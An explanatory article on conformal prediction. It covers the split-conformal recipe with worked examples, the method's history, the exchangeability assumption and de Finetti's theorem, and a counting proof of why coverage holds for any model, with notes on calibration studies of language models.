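# Conformal prediction and the exchangeability assumption

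## Prediction sets, calibration data and coverage

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of a predictive model into a set of answers that contains the correct one at a rate the user picks beforehand, such as 90%. It works with any model that maps an input to a prediction, such as a neural network or a regression line, and the rate holds however good or bad the model is. However, the new case must be *exchangeable* with the past cases used to set up the method, meaning roughly that the order of the cases carries no information. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first version in 1998, and the method has since spread through machine learning and statistics and into some industrial use.

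### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Most models already produce a number that looks like a measure of uncertainty. A classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of answers, usually gives each answer a probability, and a language model will give a percentage if a user asks how sure it is. Such numbers are called calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of answers with a stated confidence of 70% are correct. Nothing guarantees this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that a classifier's probabilities may be badly overfit, meaning that they reflect quirks of the training data.

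The gap between stated confidence and accuracy can be very large. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean stated probability of success was 0.617, and its observed success rate was 0.103. The gap is smaller on more ordinary work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents. On answers with a stated confidence of at least 90 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions and mildly overconfident in the other.

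Models can also be underconfident, as the Claude models were in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), where the task was to name the author of a text. On the same task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, with a mean stated confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found most models of June 2026 overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, but a month later found GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The same model was overconfident by 16 points in the question-answering audit. Calibration therefore seems to depend on both the model and the task, and general quality is a poor guide to it. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older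 ones. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's confidence has to check it on cases like their own.

In the conjecture study, Khaitan and colleagues found that the model was overconfident, but more often than not it gave a higher probability to the problems it solved than to those it failed to solve. Its probabilities were therefore inaccurate but still somewhat useful as a ranking. Conformal prediction requires only the ranking. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses labelled cases to work out how far down the ranking a set of answers has to reach.

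### The recipe

A case consists of an input and a *label*, the correct answer for that input, which may be a category or a number. *Calibration data* are n labelled cases that were not used to train the model. A *test point* is a new case whose label the user wants to predict. The *nonconformity score*, or score, measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction for a case. The *prediction set* contains every candidate answer whose score is at or below a *threshold*. *Coverage* is the probability that this set contains the true label. The user chooses an *error level* α, the accepted rate at which the set omits the true label, and the target coverage is then 1 − α.

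The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, named after the split between training data and calibration data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the standard recent textbook, give the recipe in essentially these steps:

1. Train the model, or take one that somebody else has trained, and hold out n labelled cases as calibration data.
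2. For each calibration case, compute the score of its correct label.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a test point, compute the score of every candidate answer and keep each answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

If the calibration data and the test point are exchangeable, the coverage is at least 1 − α for any model, any score and any n. If scores never tie, the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so it is close to the target when n is large. Both bounds apply to *marginal coverage*, which is an average over the draw of the calibration data and the test point.

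### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels each customer message as a complaint, a question or an order. It assigns each label a probability, and the three probabilities add up to one. We can define a label's score as one minus its probability. A calibration message whose correct label received a probability of 0.95 then scores 0.05, and one whose correct label received only 0.20 scores 0.80.

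Suppose nine calibration messages have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. With α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the 8th smallest score, 0.55. The prediction set includes each label for which one minus its probability is at most 0.55, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.45. With α = 0.1, the rank is 9, the threshold rises to 0.80, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.20.

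| New message | Complaint | Question | Order | Set at α = 0.2 | Set at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | complaint | complaint |
| Second | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | complaint, question | complaint, question |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | none | complaint, question, order |

The second message shows why a set is useful. A plain classifier would return "complaint" for it, just as for the first message, without showing that "question" scored almost as high.

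The empty set in the third row is compatible with the guarantee, even though the message has a label and the set is certain to miss it. Each empty set in the example counts toward the 20% of misses that the user agreed to. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) discusses the case of two possible labels, where a valid 95% method can produce a set holding both, which is sure to be right, or an empty set, which is sure to be wrong. The 95% describes the procedure before anyone has looked at the data. After seeing the set, the user may know more than the 95% expresses, and Shafer and Vovk accept that someone who would have bet at 19 to 1 beforehand might now want to withdraw the offer.

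The "+1" in the rank corrects for fitting the threshold to the calibration scores. The smallest threshold that covers a share 1 − α of nine scores would be slightly too low, because it is fitted to those nine cases and their error rate is a noisy estimate of the error rate on future ones. The recipe therefore requires at least a share (1−α)(1 + 1/n) of the calibration scores to be at or below the threshold. For n = 9 and α = 0.2, that is 8 scores out of 9, or 89%. The correction changes the result at α = 0.25, where it raises the rank from 7 to 8 and the threshold from 0.40 to 0.55. With 500 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 451, a share of 90.2%, so the correction hardly matters.

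A small calibration set also limits how small α can usefully be. With nine scores and α = 0.05, the threshold should be the score of rank ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there is no tenth score. The threshold is then infinite by convention, so every set contains every label. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the sets are uninformative. Excluding any label requires at least 19 calibration cases at 95% coverage and at least 99 at 99%.

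### What the choice of score changes

Coverage does not depend on the score, but the usefulness of the sets depends almost entirely on it. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of scores that are random noise. The sets still reach the target coverage because they contain enough randomly selected labels to include the correct one often enough. With three labels and 80% coverage, the sets contain 2.4 labels on average and are uninformative. If the scores instead rank cases by how wrong the model is, easy cases get small sets and hard cases get large ones.

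The score in the example, one minus the probability, gives the smallest sets on average, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy groups too often. A common alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to and including the candidate. The label "question" for the third message then scores 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75. The user has to recompute the calibration scores in the same way, and a small adjustment to the rule prevents empty sets.

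When the label is a number, the simplest score is the absolute error of the prediction. If the nine scores above are errors in degrees of a temperature forecast, the threshold for α = 0.2 is again 0.55, and a forecast of 18 degrees becomes the interval from 17.45 to 18.55. Every interval has the same width, even if the weather is far harder to predict in April than in July. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two remedies. One divides the error by an estimate of the noise for that input, so that the intervals are wider where the data are noisier. The other, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a model that estimates a low and a high quantile of the label. The threshold then moves both ends outwards or inwards by the same amount, and the interval need not be symmetric around a central prediction.

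### History

Angelopoulos and Bates trace the idea to Andrey Kolmogorov, who supervised Vovk in Moscow and was interested in what makes a finite sequence random. It takes a shorter computer program to single out an element that stands out from its sequence than to single out a typical one. The nonconformity score grew out of this way of measuring how much an element stands out.

The first published version appeared in *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998). It used Vapnik's support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a small number of training cases, the support vectors. The method added the new case to the training data twice, once under each label, and counted the support vectors each time. If all cases come independently from one distribution, the new case is no more likely than any other to be a support vector. Suppose that,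 under one label, the new case is one of only 40 support vectors among 801 cases. If that label is correct, an event with a chance of about 5% has occurred, so the method can predict the other label with 95% confidence.

Gammerman and colleagues tested their method on telling a handwritten 2 from a 7, using 800 training and 100 test examples from US postal data. It made 5 errors and left one case undecided, while the ordinary support-vector machine made 1 error. They concluded that optimising confidence and optimising accuracy are partly competing aims, and went on to combine the ordinary machine's predictions with confidence values from their own method. Most later work has the same structure, in which an existing model makes the predictions and a separate procedure measures their uncertainty.

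Within a year Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders had restated the method in terms of p-values, the form that became standard. The method still required retraining the model for every candidate label of every new case. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version, which trains the model only once. This makes it feasible for large neural networks, but it sets aside data that could have been used for training. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003 while he and Vovk were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The book appeared in 2005 with Gammerman as the third author and is still the main reference for the original theory.

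For some years the subject remained largely the work of this group. Academic statisticians took it up with *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012). Lei and Wasserman objected that prediction intervals from linear models are valid only if the linear model is correct, and that intervals from more flexible methods had guarantees only as the sample size grows without limit. Conformal prediction offered a guarantee at any sample size. They combined it with a standard density estimation technique and studied how narrow the resulting bands could be, as well as whether they were valid. They also stressed that the guarantee holds on average, so coverage can still be poor in parts of the data. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), by Lei, Wasserman and three colleagues, extended the approach to essentially any regression method, including cases with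 far more variables than observations. Angelopoulos and Bates credit Lei and Wasserman's group with bringing the subject to thousands of researchers, themselves included.

In 2026 the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions A* devoted a theme issue of ten articles to conformal prediction. In *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, Nguyen, Barber and colleagues report that AstraZeneca has used it to cut the number of compounds that need laboratory testing, the Washington Post to forecast ranges of likely election results, and Microsoft to detect anomalies in its Azure cloud service. Vovk and Gammerman are among the six authors, and the preface gives no figures on how well coverage has held up in any of these uses, so it is better evidence of adoption than of performance. Adoption in medicine is slow. In the December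 2022 revision of their introduction, Angelopoulos and Bates wrote that real deployments in hospitals were still to come, and the preface describes breast cancer risk assessment as ongoing work. Research on language models is growing much faster, and one article in the issue surveys 106 papers on them. For data that are not exchangeable, Nguyen and colleagues think research is most promising where the violation is moderate, and they consider time series the most radical departure from the assumption.

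## What exchangeability means

The coverage guarantee depends on the data being exchangeable. A list of cases Z₁, …, Zₙ is *exchangeable* if, for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n, the reordered list (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ). A joint distribution assigns probabilities to whole sequences of values, so the condition concerns sequences, not single cases. For example, two coin tosses are exchangeable exactly when heads then tails is as probable as tails then heads. In conformal prediction, the list has n + 1 entries, consisting of the n calibration cases and the test point.

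Shafer and Vovk give an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. Joe observes a sequence, writes each value on a tile, and hands Bill the tiles in a shaken bag. Bill knows the joint distribution of the sequence and uses it to calculate the probability of each ordering of the tiles. The sequence is exchangeable if, whatever tiles are in the bag, these probabilities are the same as those of drawing the tiles at random, one at a time, without replacement. If the bag holds 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, there are 30 distinct orderings, each with probability 1/30, and the probability that the last value Joe observed was a 4 is 2/5. Exchangeability restricts only the probabilities of the orderings, not which values end up in the bag.

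### Independence, identical distributions and exchangeability

Data drawn independently from one fixed distribution (i.i.d. data) are always exchangeable. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its members, and that product is the same in any order.

Exchangeable variables need not be independent. Suppose we draw two balls without replacement from an urn with 3 red and 7 white balls. Red then white has probability 3/10 × 7/9, and white then red has probability 7/10 × 3/9. Both equal 21/90, so the draws are exchangeable. Each draw is red with probability 3/10, but the draws are not independent, because the chance that the second ball is red falls to 2/9 if the first is red.

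Dependence can also come from something that all cases share. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, adds the same random number to every member of an i.i.d. list and proves that the result is still exchangeable. Readings from a thermometer with an unknown constant bias are an example. Each reading gives information about the bias, and so about the other readings, but the order of the readings gives no information. The test point must share the bias, so the argument no longer applies if somebody replaces the thermometer between calibration and use.

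Exchangeable cases each have the same distribution, but Kuchibhotla points out that identical distributions do not guarantee exchangeability. Suppose half of all days are wet, and each day repeats the weather of the day before with probability 0.9. The series is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change with the date, so every day has the same distribution. Any two neighbouring days are exchangeable, since dry-wet and wet-dry both have probability 0.05. Three consecutive days are not exchangeable, because dry, dry, wet has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, while dry, wet, dry has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, although both contain two dry days and one wet day.

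### De Finetti's theorem

Shafer and Vovk compare three distributions for a pair of coin tosses, all of them exchangeable. The last column follows from the other figures.

| | Two heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Two tails | Chance of heads after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin with a 0.9 chance of heads | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Either that coin or its mirror image, with equal chances | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
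| Tosses that tend to differ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the middle row, somebody picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice. The tosses are i.i.d. given the coin, but dependent if the coin is unknown, because the first toss gives information about which coin was picked. The joint distribution of the tosses is called a *mixture* of i.i.d. distributions.

De Finetti's theorem, in its modern form, is that an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if there is a random distribution P such that, given P, the members of the sequence are i.i.d. draws from P. Bruno de Finetti proved this for sequences of zeros and ones in 1929, and Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended it to much more general kinds of data in 1955. For zeros and ones, P is determined by the chance p of a one, and any particular sequence of n results with k ones has probability ∫ pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ μ(dp),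 where μ is the distribution of p. The share of ones converges to p as the sequence grows, so the infinite sequence reveals p.

The theorem fails for finite sequences, as the bottom row of the table shows. In a mixture, the probability of two heads is the average of p² over the possible coins, which is at least the square of the average p. Here the average p is 0.5, so a mixture would give two heads a probability of at least 0.25, but the probability in the table is 0.10. Negative dependence this strong is possible only in short lists. In an exchangeable list of N values, the correlation between any two must be at least −1/(N−1), since otherwise the variance of the sum of all N would be negative. The two tosses in the bottom row have a correlation of −0.6, so they cannot be part of an exchangeable list of even three tosses, where the limit is −0.5. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the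 correlation cannot be negative.

Drawing from an urn without replacement is a practical example of data that are exchangeable but not i.i.d., since the urn runs out of balls. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) separates the two assumptions with a more extreme example, a random shuffle of the numbers 1 to N. The shuffle is exchangeable, but i.i.d. draws are unlikely to produce a sequence with no repeats. For N = 10, the probability that i.i.d. draws include each number exactly once is at most 10!/10¹⁰, or about 4 in 10,000. If a sequence is the start of a much longer exchangeable one, however, its distribution is close to a mixture of i.i.d. distributions.

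### How much the i.i.d. assumption would add

Machine learning normally assumes i.i.d. data, while conformal prediction uses only the weaker assumption of exchangeability. Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman proved in 2003 that there is a limit to how much smaller prediction sets can become if one assumes i.i.d. data instead. Their result contained unspecified constants, so it had no direct use in practice. Vovk has now replaced these constants with explicit ones.

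His comparison uses *e-values*. An e-value for a candidate label is a non-negative number that a predictor computes from the past cases and the candidate. Its average is at most 1 if the assumption holds and the candidate is the true label. An e-value of 100 is strong evidence against a candidate, because the true label gets one that high at most 1 time in 100. A predictor that assumes exchangeability has to keep this average at or below 1 for a larger family of distributions than one that assumes i.i.d. data, so it has to be more conservative.

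Vovk proves that the extra caution weakens the evidence against false labels only a little when there are few labels. For every predictor of the i.i.d. type, there is one of the exchangeable type whose e-value against a false label is lower by at most a factor of e(K−1), where K is the number of possible labels and e ≈ 2.72 is Euler's number. This factor is 2.72 for two labels and about 24 for ten. The bound applies if the actual data look i.i.d. *Set and functional prediction* (Vovk, 2025) extends the comparison to labels of any kind, including numbers, by requiring good performance only on average over labels. The factor is then e, and Vovk proves that no smaller constant would work.

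His example for the factor e is a run of n zeros followed by a candidate label of 1. Under exchangeability, the 1 is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places, so it comes last with probability at most 1/(n+1). With 99 zeros, that gives an e-value of 100. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the most favourable distribution gives a 1 with probability 0.01, so the whole sequence has probability 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.0037, and the e-value is about 270. The e-values differ because exchangeability takes the bag as given, whereas under any i.i.d. distribution the bag contains exactly one 1 at most about 37% of the time. The i.i.d. predictor can use this as further evidence against the candidate.

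The bound is looser for prediction sets. Conformal prediction gives each candidate a p-value, which is the share of cases, including the new one, whose scores are at least as high as the candidate's. The set leaves out candidates whose p-value is α or less. For two labels and a predictor that ignores the order of the calibration data, Vovk's inequality allows a false label with an i.i.d. p-value of 0.0001 to have a conformal p-value of up to about 0.007. Even in this worst case, the label would be excluded at 99% coverage. Vovk calls the difference "not huge" and leaves open whether anyone can usefully exploit it. His claim covers only ruling out false labels. The i.i.d. assumption can be far more powerful for detecting that a whole data set is odd, as with the shuffled numbers.

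However, the i.i.d. assumption does little to lower the minimum number of calibration cases. That minimum exists because a conformal p-value computed from n calibration cases cannot fall below 1/(n+1). Vovk shows that in classification with few labels, predictors based on the i.i.d. assumption have roughly the same limit.

### Design and judgement

A user who replaces the i.i.d. assumption with exchangeability therefore loses little, but still has to defend exchangeability. When Jacob Bernoulli stated his law of large numbers for i.i.d. observations, Leibniz objected in letters to him that causes, and therefore probabilities, do not remain constant. Vovk recalls this objection and says he is still unsure whether the i.i.d. case is the right place to start. There are two main ways to defend exchangeability.

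One way to secure exchangeability is to draw the calibration data and the test point at random from a finite pool of cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues list this kind of sampling, uniform and without replacement, as one of the two standard sources of exchangeability, along with i.i.d. draws. It needs no assumption about how the pool arose. The cases may depend on one another, follow a trend or come from different hospitals, and the draw still makes every order equally likely. Randomly splitting a data set into a calibration part and a test part works the same way. This method secures exchangeability only for cases that could have been drawn from the pool.

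De Finetti defended the assumption as a judgement. He held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, shown by the bets they would accept, and that there is no true probability in the world for the belief to match. On this view, a person who calls cases exchangeable is reporting that they would give the cases the same probability in any order, because they have no reason to treat the order as informative. His theorem explains why that person can reason as if there were an unknown fixed chance p. The distribution μ in the formula is their opinion about p before seeing any data.

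A judgement of exchangeability has the great advantage that it can be made where no random draw is possible. Its weakness is that a person may have "no reason to treat the order as informative" because they checked and found none, or because they never checked. The coverage also becomes that person's subjective probability, which a colleague who knows more about the data need not accept.

Shafer and Vovk describe a game that tests such a judgement. Joe announces the contents of the bag and then reveals the values one at a time, from the last to the first. Before each one, Bill may bet on it at odds set by what is left in the bag, so that if k of the remaining n tiles show a certain value, the odds on it are k to n − k. Calling the sequence exchangeable amounts to predicting that Bill will not multiply his starting capital by a large factor. In the weather example, his capital would grow quickly.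 The bag holds about as many dry days as wet ones, so he gets roughly even odds, but he wins about nine times in ten by betting that each day will have the same weather as the one Joe has just revealed. Some statistical tests of exchangeability use similar bets.

### Hume's question

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic cannot establish this, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and neither can experience, because any argument from experience already assumes the resemblance. Hume's question applies directly to conformal prediction, which uses past cases to draw conclusions about a new one.

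Random sampling avoids Hume's question for predictions from a sample to the rest of an existing pool. A test point drawn at random from the pool already exists, though the user has not seen it, and is equally likely to be any of the cases there. The user does not need to assume anything about the course of nature, except that the random number generator works, and that trust does come from past experience. To predict cases that do not exist yet, the user also has to assume that they will be like the pool, which is the assumption Hume was asking about.

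De Finetti asked what someone who already judges the cases exchangeable must expect in order to be consistent. He did not try to prove that the future resembles the past. With the two possible coins in the table, the chance of heads is 0.5 before any toss and 0.82 after one head. In general, if the sequence could go on forever, a person's predictions move towards the observed frequency as the data accumulate, provided that their initial opinion did not rule that frequency out. Learning from experience therefore follows from the judgement of exchangeability, though Hume could still ask why anyone should make that judgement.

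The proviso is needed because someone who is certain that the coin is fair also judges the tosses exchangeable, but learns nothing from a thousand heads in a row. The sequence must be endless because a consistent person can judge a pair of tosses exchangeable and still think that a head makes another head less likely, as in the bottom row of the table.

Conformal prediction needs only a weaker conclusion, which holds without either condition. In any exchangeable list, the probability of n zeros followed by a one is at most 1/(n+1). Vovk describes his i.i.d. version of this bound as a form of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of another zero after n zeros as (n+1)/(n+2). Laplace's rule requires a prior in which all values of p are equally likely. The bound needs no prior, but it applies to the whole sequence in advance, like the 95% coverage of a prediction set. It does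 not imply that, after 99 zeros, the next case has a 1% chance of being a one.

### Three cases

One practical check of exchangeability is whether someone could detect a reordering of the cases. Suppose an analyst receives the cases without their dates and sources. If she can tell better than chance whether two of them have been swapped, the order carries information. Only swaps that involve the test point matter for coverage, because the method sorts the calibration scores.

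Suppose a hospital calibrates a diagnostic model on this year's patients and uses it on next year's. Exchangeability requires that swapping a patient from one year with a patient from the other be undetectable. The swap becomes detectable if the hospital buys a new scanner, if a nearby clinic closes and its patients come over, or if doctors start to record a diagnosis differently. The hospital can't randomly sample next year's patients today, so it can't ensure exchangeability by design and has to judge whether the assumption is reasonable. People who know what is about to change are best placed to make that judgement.

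Once next year's data are in, anyone can test whether they are exchangeable with this year's. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a permutation test that compares the difference between two group averages with the differences that appear after random reshuffling. The test needs a reasonable amount of data. With three scores from each year, the p-value is 0.1 even if all of next year's scores are higher than all of this year's, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three give a difference as large. Failing to detect a difference in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the years are alike.

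Randomly splitting a benchmark guarantees exchangeability by design. If a developer shuffles 2,000 test questions, calibrates on 1,000 and measures coverage on the other 1,000, no one could detect a swap between the halves. This holds even if the questions were written in batches or the model saw some of them in training, because the shuffle spreads those questions over both halves at random. A split by position would lose this guarantee, for example if the first 1,000 questions were algebra and the rest geometry.

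The developer can also spoil a good split afterwards by using the calibration half for something else, such as choosing the model's instructions. In an example from Kuchibhotla, five i.i.d. numbers have variance 1, and the average of the first four is subtracted from each. The first four then have variance 0.75 and the fifth has variance 1.25, because only the first four contributed to that average. The five numbers are therefore no longer exchangeable. Similarly, calibration questions that helped to shape the model will tend to fit it better than new ones.

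**A benchmark and real users' requests.** The developer now applies the threshold from the benchmark to what users type. Almost any swap between the two would be easy to detect, because benchmark questions are complete, carefully worded and have one agreed answer, while users send fragments, refer back to earlier messages and ask for things that no examiner would think of. The cases were not drawn from a common pool, and any informed person would say that a case's source is informative.

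Coverage could still hold, because the method uses only the scores. It would be enough for the scores of users' requests to be exchangeable with those of the benchmark, however different the texts look. To find out, the developer needs correct answers to a random sample of users' requests, and could then calibrate on that sample directly. As with the hospital, the remaining question would be whether next month's requests will be like the ones in the log.

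## Why coverage holds for any model

If exchangeability holds, the coverage guarantee follows from a short counting argument. The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so it works regardless of how accurate the model is.

### The proof with nine scores

The message classifier's nine calibration scores were 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. We now add a tenth score, that of the correct label of a new message. The user can't compute this score because the correct label is unknown, but the proof uses only its position among the ten. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

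1. The ten scores are exchangeable. Training ended before calibration began, so the score is one fixed formula that applies to every message alike. Reordering the messages reorders their scores in the same way, and since no order of the messages is more probable than another, no order of the scores is either.
2. The new score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions. It is the smallest of the ten with probability 1/10, the second smallest with probability 1/10, and so on up to the largest.
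3. The new score is at most 0.55, the 8th smallest of the nine calibration scores, exactly when it is among the 8 smallest of all ten. If it is below 0.55, at most seven calibration scores are lower, so it is in 8th position or better. If it is above 0.55, at least eight are lower, so it is 9th or 10th.
4. Eight of the ten positions are good enough, so the probability is 8/10. The prediction set contains the correct label exactly when that label's score is at most the threshold, so the coverage is 80%, averaged over the draw of both the calibration messages and the new one.

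*Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, a set of lecture slides by Tibshirani (2022), gives the whole argument in three lines. The third step is easy to skip. The user sets the threshold from only nine scores, while the probability comes from ranking ten.

The same count gives a p-value for a single candidate answer. In the third message of the earlier table, the label "complaint" had a probability of 0.40 and so a score of 0.60. Two of the ten scores, including the candidate's own, are at least that high (0.60 and 0.80), so the p-value is 0.2. The set therefore leaves "complaint" out at α = 0.2 and keeps it at α = 0.1, as in the table. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal prediction is a permutation test that the user runs once per candidate, keeping each one that would not make the new case look like an outlier.

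### From nine scores to any number

With n calibration scores and no ties, the new score is at most the k-th smallest with probability k/(n+1). The recipe sets k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Rounding up never lowers k, so the coverage is at least 1 − α. It also adds less than one to k, so the coverage is less than 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 500 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 451 and the coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%.

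Ties can't push coverage below 1 − α, but they can push it well above the upper bound. Suppose a classifier outputs one label without probabilities, and the score is 0 for that label and 1 for every other. If the classifier is right 70% of the time and the target is 80%, then with plenty of calibration data the threshold is 1, so every prediction set contains every label and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the excess over 1 − α is at most 1/(n+1) plus the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, which introduced the upper bound, suggests breaking ties at random to remove the extra term.

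The "+1" is needed because the new case also takes up a position in the ranking. Without the "+1", nine scores and α = 0.25 put the threshold at the 7th smallest score, and the coverage is 70% instead of the promised 75%. Leaving it out never lowers coverage by more than 1/(n+1).

The same argument gives the minimum size of the calibration set. The new score is the highest of the ten with probability 1/10, so even a threshold at the largest calibration score, 0.80, misses the correct label 10% of the time. The nine calibration scores put no limit on how far above 0.80 the tenth could be, so guaranteeing 95% coverage requires keeping every answer. In general, a threshold at the largest of n calibration scores gives coverage of n/(n+1), which reaches 1 − α only when n is at least 1/α − 1.

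### The two premises

The proof needs two assumptions, which Barber, Candès and colleagues treat separately in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. The calibration cases and the test point must be exchangeable. The score must either be fixed before anyone looks at those cases or come from a training procedure that treats all of them, including the test point, alike.

The ten positions are equally likely because the cases are exchangeable. Suppose the messages become harder after calibration, so that the new score lands in each of the top two positions with probability 0.25 instead of 0.1. Coverage at α = 0.2 then falls to 50%. The threshold would not change, and no one could detect the problem from the calibration data.

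The premise about the score is needed a step earlier, to get from exchangeable cases to exchangeable scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough for this step that the calibration cases and the test point are exchangeable given the training data. This holds if the training data are independent of the rest, even if they come from another country or decade. It also holds if training, calibration and test cases are all exchangeable with one another, as after a random split of one pool.

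However, the coverage guarantee fails if the calibration cases were among the training cases. In an extreme example, the classifier memorises its training messages and gives each one's correct label a probability of 1. If the nine calibration messages are among them, all nine scores are 0, so the threshold is 0. The classifier gives no label on a new message a probability of exactly 1, so every set is empty and coverage is zero. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* that coverage can be zero in this way at any sample size. They also expect calibrating on training cases to cause undercoverage in ordinary use.

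Milder forms of reuse also lower coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers, as an exercise, to explain why the guarantee is lost when a user keeps whichever of two trained models did better on the calibration data. If each model's scores are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the user keeps the model with the lower threshold on nine calibration cases, coverage falls from 80% to about 73%. If the user picks the best of 1,000 such models, it falls to about 31%. The loss would normally be much smaller in practice, because real models tend to make similar mistakes and real calibration sets are larger. The user can avoid it altogether by choosing the model using cases outside the calibration set.

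### Why the model drops out

None of the four steps depends on how good the model is. If the user swaps in another model, also trained on separate data, the ten scores change, but the new example's score is still equally likely to be in any of the ten positions. The model's quality affects only the scores and, through them, the size of the sets.

Suppose a weather model predicts 0 degrees every day. Its score is the distance between the day's temperature and zero. If nine days in ten are within 25 degrees of zero, the threshold for α = 0.1 is about 25, and the interval runs from −25 to 25 degrees every day. This interval contains the actual temperature 90% of the time, but it is too wide to be useful for packing a suitcase. A good model might give an interval of 16 to 20 degrees on a particular day, with the same coverage.

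Tibshirani shows simulations of this with 200 cases and 2,000 input variables. They compared five ways of fitting a regression, from the lasso (a linear method that drops most variables) to random forests, in three settings, one of which had a nonlinear relationship and heavy-tailed errors. Coverage was almost exactly 90% in all of them, while the average length of the intervals rose with the model's prediction error. Tibshirani calls this "both intuitive and surprising". His explanation is that a poor model's intervals include stretches of values that rarely occur, which makes the intervals longer without reducing coverage.

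The coverage guarantee is correct, but it is weaker than it first appears. Many newcomers are understandably suspicious of it because it requires so little of the model. In *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica wrote that the guarantee at first seemed almost too good to be true, and was puzzled that there seemed to be no formal requirements on the score.

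### What coverage leaves out

A rule can have 90% coverage without using any information. Suppose that for each new case, the rule returns the set of all possible answers with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. The full set always contains the correct answer and the empty set never does, so the coverage is exactly 90%. This holds without a model, calibration data or exchangeability, and it still holds if the data distribution changes, because the random choice doesn't depend on the data.

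With the three message labels, this rule returns 2.7 labels on average. Its coverage equals that of a classifier whose sets nearly always hold the one correct label, so coverage alone doesn't distinguish them. Anyone who reports 90% coverage also has to report how large the sets are, and ideally how large a crude rule's sets would be on the same task. The upper bound doesn't help, since it limits how far coverage exceeds 1 − α, not the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that when a model fits the data badly, the bound guarantees only that the intervals are no wider than needed to compensate for the model's errors.

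Shafer and Vovk call prediction sets *valid* if they have the promised coverage and *efficient* if they are small. They recommend getting validity from exchangeability first and then using stronger assumptions, such as a Bayesian model of the data, to choose the score. If the stronger assumptions are wrong, the user gets larger sets but keeps the coverage. They trace this advice to the statistician John Tukey.

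In the comments under Jessica's post, Anastasios Angelopoulos suggested treating these methods as an "insurance policy" on top of a method that models the uncertainty itself. This seems right to me in one practical respect, since most of the work of getting useful sets has to happen before calibration.

### Choosing the score

For numerical labels, the user's choice of score determines both the shape and length of the intervals. In an example Tibshirani takes from *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, dividing the plain error by an estimate of the noise cut the average length by about 11%, from 1.247 to 1.105. Coverage stayed close to 90%, at 89.7% before and 89.9% after.

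The noise estimate can be hard to get. Tibshirani points out that the easiest approach is to fit the prediction model first and then estimate the noise from its errors on the training cases. But a complex model fits those cases so closely that its errors contain little information about the noise. The user then has to set aside another part of the data or train the prediction model and the noise estimate together.

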